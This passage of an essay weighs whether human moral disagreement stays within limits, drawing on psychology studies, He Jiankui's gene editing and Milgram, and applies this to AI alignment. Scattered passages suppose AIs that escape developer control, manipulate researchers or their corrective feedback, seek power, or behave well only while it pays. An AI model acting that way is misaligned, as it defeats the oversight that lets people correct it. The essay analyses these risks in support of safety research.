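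This answer explains how people can agree about a case that their upbringing left open. It also means that we can't expect the same agreement from a learner that has seen our examples but lacks our reactions. A language model is somewhere between a person and such a learner. It learns from human text, in which people talk about green things and hardly ever about grue ones, so it can pick up which concepts people normally extend to new cases. But it may not have the reactions that led people to those concepts.

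*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) describes a simple version of this problem with made-up words. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and must then name a green circle. Colour and shape predicted the label equally well, just as harm and lack of consent did in the town. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths expect people to say "fep", because earlier psychological studies found that people tend to name objects by shape. Nothing in the examples favours shape, so the agreement comes from a bias that the learners share.

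If the learner also sees a purple diamond labelled "fep", shape no longer predicts the label, and people typically switch to colour and call the green circle a "dax". A learner who goes by overall similarity to remembered examples still can't decide, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks tend to generalise by this kind of similarity. Their networks were small classifiers that sorted points, text and images, so we can't infer from the result how a large language model extends a moral concept, but it does show that people and machines can generalise differently from an example that people find decisive.

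### An experiment with a V-shaped rule

People also differ in how they generalize from examples. The best controlled evidence comes from function learning, in which people learn to predict one number from another. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (*Individual differences in learning and transfer*, 2014) trained people on part of a V-shaped relationship and then tested them outside the training range. Herzog and Goldwater (*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, 2025) repeated the task alongside several others.

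Participants imagined that they worked for NASA and were studying an organism from Mars that absorbs the fictional "Zebon" and releases the fictional "Beros". On each of 200 training trials, they saw an amount of Zebon, guessed the amount of Beros and then saw the right answer. The amounts of Zebon were all odd numbers between 80 and 120. Beros fell to about 10 as Zebon rose towards 100, then increased by about 2.2 for every unit of Zebon above 100. The test gave no feedback and used even numbers from the same range, along with numbers outside it, from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150.

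Suppose three people are asked for the answer at 140. One continues the V and gives about 98. Another has only memorised examples, so she would say something like 51, which was roughly the answer at 119, her closest example. The third follows a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units, which also fits the training perfectly, and gives about 10. All three could have done equally well in training.

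Herzog and Goldwater recruited 96 people online and classified the 71 who learned the training items well enough. They counted the 16 who continued the V and the 12 who continued the zigzag as rule learners. The other 43 were "exemplar learners", whose answers stayed roughly flat. In the 2014 experiments too, everyone could handle new numbers inside the trained range, but only some could handle numbers outside it.

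These differences carry over to other tasks to some extent. McDaniel and colleagues gave the same people unrelated categorisation tasks over the following weeks. Those who had found the rule in the number task were less likely to be misled by superficial resemblances in the new ones. According to *Learning Introductory Biology*, working memory and fluid intelligence together accounted for only 10.4 percent of the variation in learner type in the 2014 study. That paper also followed 67 biology students classified by the number task. Both types of learner did equally well on exam questions about material they had been taught, but the rule learners did better on questions that required applying it to something new.

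"Stable" is a little strong. In Herzog and Goldwater's study, the correlations between the number task and four other tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.40. On one task, 36 of 82 people counted as rule learners, but on another only 20 of 80 did, so many people must have changed category. The researchers say that simple instructions can apparently make someone switch strategies, and they don't regard the styles as fixed traits like intelligence.

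"Exemplar learner" is also partly a leftover category, since it includes everyone who showed no sign of the V or the zigzag, even people who looked for a rule and failed to find one. In *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, Said and Fischer (2021) tested 511 people on steeply falling curves and, after training, asked them to pick the right curve out of six pictures. More than a third of those whose predictions marked them as exemplar learners could do it, and a follow-up experiment ruled out lucky guessing. These people had learned the rule but did not use it properly when making predictions. Presumably, people can also understand a moral principle perfectly well and not apply it to an unusual case.

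People may not know their own style, either. In *Individual Differences in Student Learning*, McDaniel, Wally and colleagues (2025) compared the number task with questionnaires on whether students study for deep understanding or to memorise, and found no link. Herzog and Goldwater generally did find one when they asked people how they had approached a particular task. So people may be able to report what they just did but judge poorly how they learn in general. If morality is similar, we can't reliably predict someone's verdict on a new case by asking for her principles.

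These experiments used numbers, shapes and biology exams, and none included a moral question. People learn morality from explanations, stories and arguments rather than from 200 trials with a correct answer after each one, and they care about the result. The task also had an official right answer outside the trained range, though the zigzag learners could reasonably dispute it, whereas ethics has no such answer that everyone accepts. The experiments do show that identical performance on familiar items can hide large differences in how people handle new ones, and that these differences can be somewhat persistent and mostly unrelated to intelligence. This makes the account of Harriet and Colin more plausible, but it doesn't show that people like them exist.

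The memorisers' answers never went far outside the range they had already seen, while the people who continued the V went far beyond it. There may be another parallel with moral judgement here, though it is speculative. A person who judges a new case by its nearest precedent will seldom recommend anything radical, whereas the heroin-filled universe and the stone cubes come from following a rule however extreme the result. If most people are partly guided by precedent, this might be one reason why their verdicts on strange cases are fairly moderate.

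### What people do when the pattern runs out

Participants in the Zebon experiment have to enter a number, but people facing a moral problem have more options. They often notice first that the case is strange.

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong gives an example designed to produce this reaction. An AI runs a company and is supposed to increase its value to shareholders. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The public dislikes this, the government bans the bears and the company closes. The AI planned all of this, including the outcome for the shareholders, who now own the only bears in existence. The bears bring them prestige, listen well and manage their social media accounts excellently.

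Armstrong expects readers to feel that they need to think and find out more, as he does. He is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he notes that people keep pets, and he would want to know whether the bears can suffer. He argues that people handle such a case by connecting it to things they already have views on, like the use of human tissue or the relationship between master and servant. The result may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. Similarly, someone who thinks of the widower's chatbot as a portrait of his wife will probably allow it, while someone who thinks of it as an impersonation probably won't. So two people with exactly the same values could reach different verdicts, which the formula with *a* leaves out.

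Even so, Armstrong thinks that people's extensions of their values "don't tend to fail disastrously", at least when people have to act on them. For example, people rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the moral way to raise a share price. He infers that a superintelligent AI, which would constantly face situations no human has considered, must learn to extend values much as humans do.

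His premise is weaker than he makes it sound. He doesn't count the failures, and he concedes that humans are much more likely than AIs to do something "actively evil". He is comparing humans with AIs that would be lethally indifferent to us. People seldom make that mistake, but many people in history have extended their values to a new situation and done terrible things as a result.

The skill he describes also has parts that can fail separately. You have to notice that a case is new in a way that matters, work out which concepts apply to it, and weigh them. Harriet, Colin and Beth differ only in the weighing. An AI could weigh considerations well and still go wrong because it treated the teddy bears as an ordinary product launch. If it noticed that the case was new in a way that mattered, it could at least stop and ask somebody.

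People also argue about new cases and change their minds. In a later essay on alignment, Carlsmith calls a careful version of this "human-like philosophy". A philosopher proposes a principle, such as maximising pleasure, and tests it on cases like the trolley problem. If the principle implies an answer that seems wrong, she can revise the principle or decide that her reaction was mistaken. She continues until her principles and her judgements about cases fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This process can also change verdicts on familiar cases. For example, someone who grew up eating meat may decide that eating it is wrong.

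Arguing doesn't guarantee agreement. Carlsmith allows that different people might refine the same values in different ways and reach different conclusions. He also points out that ethics provides no experimental feedback. A forecaster eventually finds out whether she was right, but someone who decides that it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments never makes an observation that settles whether he was right.

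Carlsmith suspects that for some of these questions there is no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts, only a way that we would recognise as ours. If so, teaching an AI ethics is less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a particular culture. A superintelligent AI would know how humans would extend their concepts, so he thinks the main difficulty is getting it to extend them that way itself.

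This sounds close to Armstrong's conclusion, but Carlsmith thinks much less depends on it. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone or escaping from its developers' control is unacceptable. Many other philosophical mistakes are survivable, and people make them all the time. An AI that is unsure can often ask. He proposes first building AIs that avoid the obvious disasters, then using them to help with the cases that demand a closer match to human judgement.

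I find this more persuasive than the claim that an AI must extend every value as we would, since people extend some values differently from each other. But Carlsmith identifies manipulation as an important exception. The line between honest persuasion and manipulation is subtle even between people, and a superintelligent AI would have ways of influencing us that we could not understand, let alone classify. We can't postpone this problem until we have more human-like AIs, because the AIs that researchers use to build them could already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

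## What keeps people trustworthy when they disagree?

You might trust someone you disagree with to settle a hard moral question for you, or you might trust her only not to do serious harm or seize control. For example, a couple with frozen embryos may think their doctor is completely wrong about what an embryo is worth. They wouldn't let him decide what happens to their embryos, but they would still let him put either partner under anaesthetic.

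The optimistic reply requires trust only on matters of harm and control. Americans are divided over destroying spare embryos, so if that question has a right answer, a large share of them have it wrong, and it would not be sensible to trust everyone's verdict. Yet people on both sides work together and share school runs without fearing each other, and the third premise claims only this kind of trust. Anyone who wants an AI to make moral decisions on other people's behalf, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient, must also trust its verdicts. The fact that people who disagree can live together without harm is not evidence that those verdicts can be trusted.

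The distinction blurs when someone judges that serious harm is right. A man who believes that an animal laboratory is a torture chamber may conclude that he ought to burn it down. He probably won't. If he can't bring himself to endanger the night guard, he will remain safe even when he could avoid getting caught, which wouldn't be true if he only feared prison.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

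The largest field test of whether people behave well when they could get away with behaving badly used lost wallets. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, a research assistant went to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, told the employee he had found the wallet around the corner, and hurried off without leaving his details. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a grocery list, a key, and business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers then waited up to 100 days for someone to email the owner.

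Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Reporting there rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger.

Few people predicted this. When the researchers asked 299 members of the public to guess the American results, their average guess for the return rate fell from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with the large sum. They overestimated the rate for empty wallets and expected more people to give in to temptation as the sum grew. A group of 279 leading economists expected the rate to stay about flat.

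Cohn and colleagues think two motives explain why employees reported lost wallets more often when the wallets held money. One is concern for the owner. A key is valuable only to its owner, and employees reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money and no key. The other is reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but a key made no reliable difference to that feeling. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the effect of money, since security cameras, onlookers and differences between American states' lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change it.

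A rate of 51 percent is not overwhelming evidence of trustworthiness, and countries ranged from 14 to 76 percent. People who didn't send an email hadn't necessarily stolen the wallet, though. A replication in China that also went back for the wallets found more honesty than the emails had suggested. It linked keeping wallets safe to collectivist culture, but Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied that the link came from a statistical error and disappeared once they corrected it. The test may also make people look more honest than they are. The employees were at work, where looking after lost property is often part of the job. They had just watched a stranger behave honestly, and Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests this may have prompted them to do the same.

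The situation was also familiar. Children learn early what to do with other people's lost things, and presumably few of these employees believed that a wallet belongs to whoever finds it. So the study shows that when people already agree on what is right, many do it without being forced, but it involved no new moral question and no disagreement.

### From a dangerous opinion to a dangerous act

Several things can stop a person who reaches an unusual moral verdict from doing serious harm, and the most obvious is care for others. Care doesn't depend on having the right moral theory, because someone who feels for the victim will hesitate even when his theory implies that he should do the harm. But care can also push people towards risky acts. For example, a scientist who pities couples with HIV has a motive to experiment on their embryos.

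People who hold different moral theories also share prohibitions. A utilitarian and a Catholic explain differently why forgery is wrong, but neither expects the other to forge a signature. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, suggest that people generally can't tell which of their society's rules are vital for cooperation and which are silly, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. If so, people will often follow a vital rule without knowing what it is for. This is useful when someone has a clever argument for an exception, but less useful when a technology is so new that nobody has a rule for it.

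A willingness to wait can also help keep people trustworthy when they disagree about new technologies. People who disagree about whether an act is right can still agree not to do it yet, or to leave the decision to a committee that none of them fully trusts. Waiting is most attractive when the act can't be undone but could still be done later. But waiting also harms some people, such as a child who inherits a disease that an earlier treatment would have prevented.

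Law and professional rules require even less agreement. A researcher who thinks ethics boards are a waste of time still has to complete their paperwork. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation, which often happens after the damage. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* describes a girl in China who died after an experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life. The scientist was fired only after her death.

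Finally, one person's power is limited. Most large harms require money, equipment and the help of other people, any of whom may refuse or call the police. Unlike the other safeguards, this limit works equally well against someone with no conscience and no fear of prison.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human genome editing declared that using embryo editing to produce children would be irresponsible at that time. He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) gives the court's account. From 2016 He worked on bringing embryo editing into fertility treatment. He and two colleagues from medical institutions in Guangdong, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, set out to edit the CCR5 gene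 so that babies would be immune to HIV. He forged ethics documents and recruited couples affected by HIV, and the team implanted edited embryos without verifying that the method was safe or effective. Two women gave birth to three babies.

He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited babies, a pair of twins, in November 2018. Chinese officials and scientists quickly denounced the work, and a hospital linked to it suggested that someone had forged its ethical approval (Shepherd and Ruwitch, 2018, *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*). An open letter, published in English in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*, had 122 signatures. On 28 November the organisers of a second summit called the procedure irresponsible in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee* (2018), citing the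 weak medical reason for it, the poor study design, the failure to protect the patients and the secrecy.

Thirteen months later, the court in Shenzhen convicted all three men of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang got two years, and Qin got 18 months with a two-year reprieve. China then changed its criminal code to ban implanting gene-edited embryos in people, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

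He Jiankui's opinion about embryo editing wasn't very unusual, but he was in the minority in judging that he could do it at once, in secret and on his own authority. Almost half of Americans told Pew in 2016 that they would want such editing for their own baby. The summit organisers who condemned him wrote in the same statement that editing embryos could become acceptable, given independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative and long-term follow-up.

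He also broke older rules that have nothing to do with gene editing, for instance by forging an ethics review. This helps the optimist, because it suggests that He's views on embryos did not make him untrustworthy. Plenty of people share those views and have never forged anything. But someone who is sure he is right about a new question has a motive to break old rules that stand in his way, so we can't treat the two failings as unrelated. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court gave a less flattering motive, "the pursuit of personal fame and gain". He pleaded guilty, but the court heard the case in private and these accounts come from Chinese state media, so his real motives are hard to judge.

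Nothing stopped He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies. The 2015 declaration did not bind him, the ethics review depended on documents that he could forge, and the two colleagues who might have refused to help joined in. Mullin (2026) points out in *Baby Maker* that he was punished only after three girls had been born with changes to their DNA that they can pass on to their children.

It is harder to establish what the response did prevent, because nobody can count the experiments that didn't happen. It took He out of research for about three years and may have deterred imitators, but it didn't change his mind. Slashdot's *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he has a private laboratory in Beijing and $7 million from donors. He now wants to edit embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease. Because China still bans this, he plans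 to hold trials in South Africa. He says the three girls are healthy and in primary school.

The biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie is a useful comparison with He. According to NPR (2025), her company was the first to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies, and she said she wanted to do it "in the light". US regulations forbid it, and Stein reports that her current startup, Origin Genomics, is testing its technology on cells while arguing that the ban should be reconsidered. Tie and He probably agree about a good deal. But someone who thinks she is badly wrong about embryos can still trust her in the sense the reply requires, as long as she keeps trying to change the rule rather than evade it.

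Restraint that rests only on custom may be weakening. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Columbia University team that edited single-cell embryos without letting any develop into a baby. The genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor said that, with no strict regulation in the United States, the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement". Such an agreement restrains only people who care what their peers think.

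### A hundred and one judges

Disagreement can itself protect people, provided that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a judge gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time. With three such judges voting independently, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

That is a small gain, but it grows with the number of judges. With 101 of them, the majority is right whenever at least 51 are, and the probability of that is

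*P* = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. This comes to about 98 percent. If the 101 judges are identical, they all vote the same way, and the majority is right 60 percent of the time, exactly as often as one judge alone.

The result is a case of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which depends on strong assumptions. The question must have two possible answers, one of them right. Judges must vote honestly, and each must be right more often than not. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, so a large group of people with the same prejudice does worse than one of them alone. The judges' errors must also be independent, which is never quite true of people who grew up with the same schools and newspapers. Suppose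 that half the time all 101 judges copy their answer from one newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time, and otherwise think for themselves. The majority is then right 79 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98).

The most contentious assumption is that moral questions have right answers, but disagreement can protect people even if they don't. Suppose a president who has lost an election needs ten officials to falsify the count, and each has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 70 percent if they are identical and so all decide the same way. This protection requires only that the plan needs every official and that they decide independently. Obedience experiments and atrocities show that a common authority can make people comply together, and ten copies of one AI would resemble the identical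 officials.

Independence is dangerous, however, when an act needs only a few people. Suppose 300 laboratories could each produce a gene-edited baby, and each has a 1 percent chance of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If all the laboratories made the same decision, the chance would be only 1 percent, but all 300 would then go ahead at once. He Jiankui needed only a few collaborators and some willing couples, so he could proceed without the support of most geneticists or of the 122 scientists who signed the letter condemning him.

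A varied population helps prevent harms that need wide cooperation, such as a coup, but does little to prevent harms that a small group can cause alone. People have been fairly safe partly because small groups have rarely been able to do much harm.

### Institutions, self-interest or care

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that people live together peacefully because of conventions, norms and institutions. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people who reasoned well for long enough would agree on a single ethics. They think some disagreements would persist no matter how much education, information and time to think people had. They compare society to a patchwork quilt whose patches never match, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

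People don't have to approve of an institution for it to keep them trustworthy. They may accept an unwelcome ruling because they think the court had the right to make it, or because they have no choice, as when the US government enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. They may also profit from the arrangement or be used to it. A society can function while many of its members only act as if they agree with its rules. He Jiankui fits this description fairly well, since he apparently still wants to edit embryos and is looking for a country where it is allowed.

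The paper relies on argument rather than experiment, and it leaves more room for shared morality than its rejection of convergence suggests. Leibo and colleagues concede that tolerant societies often rely on widely held norms of procedure and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these as human inventions that particular societies defend, not as timeless truths. But even an invented prohibition restrains people only if enough of them accept it, so their account doesn't show that institutions could work among people with no shared morals.

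It also leaves open which reason for obeying matters most. Two readers of a 2024 essay by Carlsmith argued about this. The essay asks whether people's values might differ so much that any one person with enormous power would create a future the rest of us would find worthless. One reader replied that if strangers with different values were dangerous in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad news, and it doesn't seem to be. This reader thinks people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and that they obey the law and trade with strangers because doing so benefits them. Fraud is usually a bad bet even for someone with no conscience, because he can rarely be certain of getting away with it, and people stop dealing with a known cheat.

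The other reader answered that most people care about each other for their own sake, and that society depends on this. A small minority, perhaps 1 percent, treat everyone else purely as a means. They keep promises only while it suits them and betray people when it doesn't, and even in such small numbers they do a great deal of damage. Scams are possible only because most people are honest enough that trusting a stranger is usually sensible.

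The lost wallets count against the idea that self-interest is almost the only thing keeping people trustworthy. An employee who pocketed the money ran little risk, and a larger sum should have tempted more people, yet more employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held more money. The reader who stressed self-interest could reply that $94 is a small temptation, and that nearly half the wallets with $13.45 drew no email. That is fair, and we can't tell from the study what the same people would do with a million dollars or an army.

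Law probably works as well as it does because most people care about others, so it has to restrain only a minority. In a city of a million people, if 1 percent would rob anyone they could rob safely, the police have to deter 10,000 people. If 90 percent would, they have to deter 900,000, including most of the police themselves. Selfish citizens would all benefit from honest policing, but each would prefer that somebody else paid for it and took the risks. Self-interest still helps explain why the minority mostly behaves, and why people whose values clash can do business.

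These explanations lead to different plans for AI. Leibo and colleagues would spend less effort on perfecting the values of any single system and more on spreading power among many. They want different communities to shape the AI systems they use, and several overlapping authorities to monitor and penalise those systems. They expect some AIs to seek power, as some people do, and think the main danger is that one will succeed. In case an AI manipulates or ignores the feedback meant to correct it, they propose decentralised feedback that grows stronger when something tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how to design it.

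If self-interest keeps people trustworthy, humans could tolerate living alongside an AI with odd values as long as it gains more by trading and obeying the law than by taking what it wants. The reader who took this view doubted that humans would be worse off among 72 billion AIs of roughly human ability, unless the AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against people. On this view, developers should make sure that AIs have something to lose, and should worry most about any AI that could win a fight against humans.

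If care is what matters, that plan would fill the world with the kind of agent that is already harmful at 1 percent of the population. An AI that behaves well only because it benefits from doing so would be safe only while it benefited. Developers would have to give their models concern for people that doesn't depend on rewards or penalties. To check that they had succeeded, they would need something like the lost wallet, where the model could gain by doing wrong and has no reason to think that anyone will find out. Watching a model follow rules under supervision wouldn't be enough.

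## Does human moral disagreement stay within limits?

Safety depends less on how often people disagree than on how extreme their disagreements get, and polls are bad at measuring this. If one person in a thousand thought it acceptable to poison a reservoir, a survey of 237 people would have a 79 percent chance (0.999²³⁷) of including no one with that view, which would make the public look unanimous.

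The outer limits also depend on whose verdicts we count. If we count everyone who has ever lived, the limits have to be wide enough to include Heinrich Himmler's verdicts. The claim that human disagreement stays within limits is only worth discussing if it specifies a group and the conditions its members live in, such as Danes today in peacetime. We can then ask what keeps the limits where they are.

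### Six genes at ten percent

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people are very alike. Complex adaptations need many genes working together. Suppose gene B is useful only alongside gene A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps its carrier, so natural selection can't favour B much until nearly everyone has A. Once other genes depend on A, a change to A is likely to break something, so selection preserves A.

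Sexual reproduction also shuffles the genes in every generation. If an adaptation needed six genes and each were carried by 10 percent of the population, only one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶), and that person's children would probably inherit an incomplete set. Yudkowsky concludes that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal within a species, except for differences between the sexes. The remaining variation is minor. For example, one bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He cites joy, anger and disgust, which he says people in every known culture feel and show with the same facial expressions, though some psychologists now dispute that the expressions are universal. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had used similar reasoning in 1990, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, to explain how people can share one human nature when each person's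 genes are unique.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that different genetic types can coexist if each does better when it is rare. For instance, a few cheats might prosper among trusting people but do badly among other cheats. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), a reply on the same website, adds that minor adaptations can spread fast and have powerful effects. Small differences are also enough for moral disagreement. Harriet, who judged acts only by harm, and Colin, who judged them only by consent, could have had the same emotional machinery.

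The genetic argument also allows for some people to lack a psychological mechanism that others share, because one mutation can disable it. If compassion needed 20 genes, each intact in 99.9 percent of people, about 2 percent of people would lack it (1 − 0.999²⁰). They would barely affect the spread of disagreement, but they could greatly extend its outer limits.

Another reader raised a harder problem, which is that whatever all humans share can't rule out a view that some human has held, since human nature evidently allowed that person to hold it. What humans share may well limit their values, but we have to look at actual societies to find those limits.

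### Sixty societies and an admired thief

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), they predicted that every society would approve of seven things: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for exceptions. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis checked the relevant ones.

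Of the 962 moral judgements of these behaviours in the study, 961 were favourable. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

The evidence covers property in 54 societies but fairness in only nine. If a quarter of all societies condemned fair division, there would still be about a 7.5 percent chance (0.75⁹) that nine picked at random all approved of it. Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly people held each value or which they put first. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

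A bigger problem for the optimist is that none of the seven values forbids killing or hurting people. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, guessed that punching a stranger in the face would get you into trouble anywhere, and suggested that a rule against this might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or property. The coding rules counted avenging a dead relative as family loyalty, and counted not stealing "from your group at least" as respect for property. A slaveholder could approve of all seven values, and Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, listing "each other" among the things people could own. Every society might agree that fairness is good but disagree completely about whom to treat fairly.

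There is some evidence that people in different societies judge crimes similarly. In their supplement, Curry and colleagues list an older survey in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia largely agreed on how far to tolerate various offences and how severely to punish them. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven short stories to 237 adults in California, a Ukrainian village and five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. The stories included a man stealing a stranger's money, a man beating his wife without provocation and a man raping a woman he didn't know. On average, 95 percent of listeners called the act bad or extremely bad, and nobody found more than one of the seven acceptable.

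The researchers then asked how bad each act would be if it had happened long ago, or in a distant society, or if a local authority had said it was "not bad". Distance in time or place softened people's judgements in all seven societies. An authority's approval did so in four, with weaker tendencies in the same direction in the other three. Some participants may have changed their answers because they were asked repeatedly, but it is still worrying that people in very different places were more lenient under these conditions towards serious wrongs they condemn near home.

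### Runaway trolleys and crying on the bus

People also agree, up to a point, about when killing is acceptable. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to a website judged three versions of the trolley problem: the standard one, one in which the single victim's body stops the trolley, and one in which the bystander has to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. In the average country, 81 percent accepted the sacrifice in the standard version, 72 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third. Acceptance fell in that order in all 42 countries.

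*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports a similar pattern among Russians and Westerners, men and women, and young and old. All these groups judged harm worse when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, when someone caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, and when it involved physical contact.

Sharing these principles doesn't make people agree about what to do. In a country where 51 percent would push the man, two people picked at random give opposite answers about half the time, the most a yes-or-no question allows. Acceptance of sacrifice also varied a lot between countries, and was higher where people can easily make new friends. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy.

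About a third of the participants were young, college-educated men, so the sample does not represent any of the 42 countries well. The study also could not have shown the outer limits of disagreement, because it offered a choice between saving five people and refusing to kill one, and respectable philosophers defend both.

The agreement is broader on milder matters. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports how 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors, such as singing, arguing and flirting, in ten settings, including a library, a bus and a funeral. The 150 combinations ranked similarly across societies, and the researchers call the variation between societies "relatively small". But crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies for which the researchers report a comparison with a survey 20 years earlier,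 and flirting had become less acceptable in most of them.

These are norms about manners, and more than half the participants were students. The researchers averaged the ratings within each society, which hides any disagreement among its members. Ethics committees also required them to drop questions about kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia, and questions about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so the data lack some of the answers most likely to differ.

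### What whole societies have accepted

Slavery was legal or customary in much of the world for most of recorded history. Mauritania, the last country to abolish it, did so in 1981. In a 2016 study of 93 traditional Austronesian societies, Watts and colleagues found evidence of human sacrifice in 40. In Rwanda in 1994, ordinary citizens joined soldiers and militias in killing at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

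A society can accept a practice that some of its members reject. Enslaved people presumably did not accept slavery, and Aristotle, who defended it in his *Politics*, mentions contemporaries who thought it rested only on force. But slavery and human sacrifice lasted too long, and too many people helped run them, for a few exceptionally cruel people to be responsible. People in stable societies, under no unusual pressure, have judged that they may buy a child, or kill a captive to please a god.

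Some of them may have shared our values. An Aztec priest who believed that the sun would stop without human blood disagreed with us about how the sun works, and someone with our values who held the same belief might also have sacrificed a captive.

Slavery is harder to explain as a disagreement about facts. Slaveholders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, but those beliefs were convenient, and slaveholders saw the suffering every day. Most of them probably valued kindness and fairness but thought they owed slaves very little of either. That is a difference in values, even if a questionnaire about general values wouldn't detect it. Such questionnaires predict conduct poorly even in ordinary life, a problem that *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* tries to explain.

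### Obedience in New Haven

In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began testing how much harm people would do on a stranger's instructions. An experimenter told each volunteer to punish another man's mistakes with electric shocks, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Psychiatrists whom Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In the experiment he published in 1963, 26 of 40 men did, many of them sweating and trembling.

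Few of Milgram's volunteers seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. When he let volunteers choose the shock level, 38 of 40 never went above 150 volts. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth went to the end, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. When two other supposed volunteers refused to go on, 4 of 40 continued to the end. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, none of 20 did.

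Jerry Burger repeated Milgram's experiment for a 2009 paper but stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy percent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent at the same point in Milgram's version. In a 2017 Polish study by Doliński and colleagues, which also stopped early, 72 of 80 people pressed all ten available buttons.

In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only 56 percent of participants said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and a later reanalysis found that those who believed were less likely to obey to the end. The obedience rate among people who think they are torturing someone may therefore be well below the 65 percent Milgram reported, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower to match what the psychiatrists expected.

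Milgram's volunteers seem to have had ordinary values that failed in a situation they had never faced. In everyday life, obeying a scientist rarely conflicts with not hurting people. Like Harriet and Colin, the volunteers had never needed to know their priorities, and they had to work them out while a man screamed in the next room.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

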